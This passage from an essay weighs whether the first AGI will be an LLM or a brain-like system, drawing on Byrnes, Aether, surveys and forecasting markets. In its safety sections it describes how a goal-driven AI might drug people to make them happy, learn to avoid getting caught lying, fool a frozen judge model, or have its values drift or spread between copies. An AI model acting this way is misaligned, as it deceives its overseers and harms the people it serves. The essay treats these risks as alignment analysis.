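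In this analogy, leaving the atmosphere corresponds to going beyond human knowledge, as the AIs in Byrnes's sealed box would have to do. A system that started from LLM weights would count as a rocket if it could keep making discoveries beyond that point. However, the analogy assumes that LLMs face a limit as definite as the edge of the atmosphere, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

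### Byrnes's two possible futures

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that the classification hardly matters for the safety of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is much better than people at figuring things out in practically every field. He sees two possible routes to ASI. In one, LLMs continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, never go far beyond human data, and eventually lose out to another paradigm. In the other, someone finds a way to make LLMs go far beyond human data, but only by changing them so much that their abilities no longer come mainly from imitation.

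He expects the first. People sometimes assume that this would put AGI far in the future, but the Astral Codex Ten essay disagrees. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If *T* years have passed since the last major advance, the chance that no equally big advance comes in the next *t* years is

T ÷ (T + t)

The essay dates the transformer to nine years ago. This gives a 75% chance (9 ÷ 12) of waiting at least three more years for an equally important advance, and a 25% chance of one sooner. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the essay dates to 16 years ago, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

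This estimate is very rough because it depends only on the time since one earlier event. The next big advance might also leave AGI as far away as before, for example if it is a better way to predict text. But the essay is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself imply a long wait. Byrnes's own guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

They differ more about what the change would look like. Astral Codex Ten expects developers to try new ideas when LLMs stop improving, give the best one all their existing computing power, and continue from about where LLMs left off. Byrnes expects a sudden jump. He thinks a human-level AGI could run, and even train from scratch, on something like a single gaming GPU. He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive prototype from superintelligence. If he is right, brain-like AGI could look far behind LLMs until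 shortly before it overtook them, so today's gap would be a poor guide to which comes first.

LLMs might also discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, when he expected LLMs to be useful research tools in the way that search engines are. He explained how a powerful algorithm could remain undiscovered by pointing out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The example still shows that a much-wanted discovery can take a very long time, but Claude's part in the proof makes it more plausible that an LLM could play more than a minor role in finding the missing algorithm. If an LLM did invent brain-like AGI, whether LLM-based AGI had come first would depend on whether that LLM already counted as AGI.

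### Would both routes be equally dangerous?

Byrnes believes that both routes lead to the same safety problem. He argues that any AI that goes far beyond imitation has to choose actions for their expected results, which he calls consequentialism. Such an AI looks for whatever achieves its goal, so if the goal is for a person to be happy, it might drug them by force. Similarly, a penalty for lying can teach an AI to avoid getting caught.

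Byrnes applies this to LLMs. He argues that to develop new fields of science for centuries, an LLM would have to keep changing its weights. It couldn't learn a new field by imitation, because nobody would have written about it yet. It would have to generate ideas itself, and something would have to decide which ones to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right, its errors would build up. He concludes that it would have to select ideas by their results, and that this selection would gradually dilute the friendly habits it had acquired from human text.

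One commenter objected that an LLM could become goal-directed and still have human-like goals, because it would have started by imitating people. Another thought this was more than 50% likely to work for LLM-based AGI. The latter suggested continuing character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person, for as long as the model kept learning. In the example of the LLM that trains every night, if character training made up 5% of each night's material, its share of all the training would rise towards 5%, while pretraining's share would shrink towards zero. The commenter also pointed out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values.

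Byrnes found the suggestion interesting but doubted that it would work. Character training relies on patterns in human text, where someone who promises to be honest usually then tells the truth. If everyone who made that promise had immediately lied, training a model on the same promise would teach it to lie. He expects the method to become less reliable as the weights move away from their pretrained state. Developers could instead use a separate model with frozen weights to judge the learner's behaviour. But a powerful learner might fool the judge, and small corrections might not stop the drift.

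This explains how character training could eventually fail, but not how soon. An LLM working in a company would also deal with people every day and keep seeing the word "honest" used in the ordinary way, so the drift that Byrnes describes is more likely in an LLM cut off from people.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the small research organisation Aether, takes a position between the two. It gives several ways in which an LLM's values might change at work:

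- The job itself might reward bad behaviour. People who are paid for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an LLM might learn something similar.
- An LLM that noticed a conflict between being helpful and being harmless might resolve it by putting one above the other, then save that conclusion for later.
- Copies of a model that shared memories or weight updates could pass values on to one another.

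The Aether researchers are nevertheless cautiously optimistic that character training will improve, and they suggest that developers could require a small amount of it every day. They think the risks are much worse if there is no limit on how far a model can drift from the version developers tested, and if nobody can read what it has learned. By that standard, an LLM with readable notes is considerably safer than one that changes its weights every night, even if both start from the same model.

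Byrnes's claim is more convincing for a superintelligence that has been learning for centuries than for the first AGI. An LLM that has just become able to run a company would already have learned a lot about what people value, and its developers would need to preserve its good behaviour. An agent trained from random weights would have no such starting point, so its developers would need a reward function that produced good behaviour in the first place. Evolution did this in humans through social instincts, and Byrnes is trying to work out how. Even if both systems ended up equally dangerous, their developers would have different work at the start, so which one came first would still matter.

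### What surveys and forecasts ask

The best-known survey on this subject, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's claim that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs. The Decoder reported it under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

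The survey's question was broader than those reports suggest, because "current AI approaches" includes RL and planning systems such as MuZero. It was also narrower, because it was only about scaling. Byrnes could answer "unlikely" because he thinks LLMs use the wrong algorithm. *Real AGI* is compatible with the same answer, because it says LLMs still need a few additions, which it describes as relatively easy. We can therefore infer from the 76% that most respondents expected something to be missing, but not whether they expected AGI to be an LLM.

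The survey is also limited by its sample and timing. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 53% were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, for which the report warns of self-selection. The survey's panel finished its work in spring 2025, before much of the recent growth in RL.

Forecasting sites have to be more precise, because someone has to decide how each question resolves. On Manifold, where people bet play money on questions written by other users, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* defines a transformer as a network in which attention does more than half the work of combining information from different tokens. For hybrids, it measures this by the number of weights in the relevant layers. If those details are secret, the answer depends on how the developers describe their model.

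This definition is clear, but it doesn't match the dispute about brain-like AGI. An agent trained from random weights with a programmed reward would count as a yes if it used a transformer. An LLM built on Mamba would count as a no, even if it had learned everything by predicting human text.

Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* has the opposite problem. It requires a system that is unambiguously both an LLM and an AGI, and users vote to settle disputes. One trader complained that it could never resolve to no. That seems right, since however many LLMs fail, another might still succeed.

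A third Manifold question is whether adjustments to today's LLMs will be enough to produce AGI, and it requires decisions to go through the LLM part of the system. Its creator explained in the comments that an LLM with extra memory, or with programs that evaluate its output, would still count, but an AGI based on something like AlphaGo would not. A MuZero-like agent initialized with LLM weights fits both descriptions.

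At various times, traders have put the chances for these three questions at 44%, 74% and 19%. These estimates can be consistent with each other, because someone could believe both that LLMs are capable of reaching AGI and that another kind of system will get there first. The prices are weak evidence, though, because some of these markets are tiny. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, which gave an 80% chance for the start of 2027 and 52% for 2030, had only four traders.

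Even narrow questions can be ambiguous. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters in the Top General AI by 2030?* asked what "transformer-based" meant, and whether a transformer could count as based on ResNet, an earlier design it borrowed a component from. Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* avoids the problem by using a poll to decide what counts as an LLM.

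Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* was much easier to settle because it asked about an announcement rather than about the AI. The answer was no. A question about whether a company will claim that its AGI is brain-like could be settled the same way, but it would mainly measure how companies choose to advertise.

### Better questions

Byrnes used to predict that LLMs would plateau. He told Liron that "plateau" was the wrong word, because LLMs might keep improving for as long as chess engines have and still never match a human brain in certain respects. This claim is more careful, but it can be tested only if he specifies those respects. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* similarly recommends defining a series of milestones for continual learning and asking in what order they will arrive.

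One forecasting question already takes this approach. Metaculus asks when the public will be able to use a model with neuralese recurrence, in which the model passes its internal activations back to itself instead of relying on written words. Forecasters estimated December 2027. One of the limits in Byrnes's argument about learning linear algebra is that a frozen LLM's deepest layers can reach its early ones only through the tokens it writes. A model with neuralese recurrence would avoid that limit. The question can be answered fairly definitely without deciding whether such a model is still an LLM.

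Each of the five criteria can become a question of this kind. The questions in the table are about the first AI that can found a company and run it for years without human help.

| Criterion | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | Did it train on a collection of human text before it began learning from its own actions? | Check the training records. |
| Continual learning | Can it master ten invented subjects in a row, each of which depends on the one before, without human help? | Test it on the tenth subject, then test it again with its original weights restored and with its notes removed. |
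| Model-based RL | Does it change its plan when researchers alter its prediction of a result, or its estimate of how well things are going? | Change the relevant activations while it is working. |
| Built-in reward function | Would an identical system whose reward was always zero ever develop purposeful behaviour? | Train a smaller copy with the reward set to zero. |
| Competence that does not come from imitation | Did any stage of training turn its predictions of human behaviour directly into its own behaviour? | Check the training code. |

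The questions about learning from scratch and imitation can have different answers. An agent could train on human text to improve its world model but choose every action according to expected reward, without ever learning to act by imitation.

Several of these answers would require the developer's cooperation, but outsiders could try two of the tests that Byrnes suggested to Liron. In one, a person spends a year inventing an unusual programming language, keeps it off the internet, and then competes with an LLM at using it. In the other, a fast LLM has a month to practise controlling a robot with a strange body by joystick, without RL. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would do badly at both, though he isn't completely sure about the programming language.
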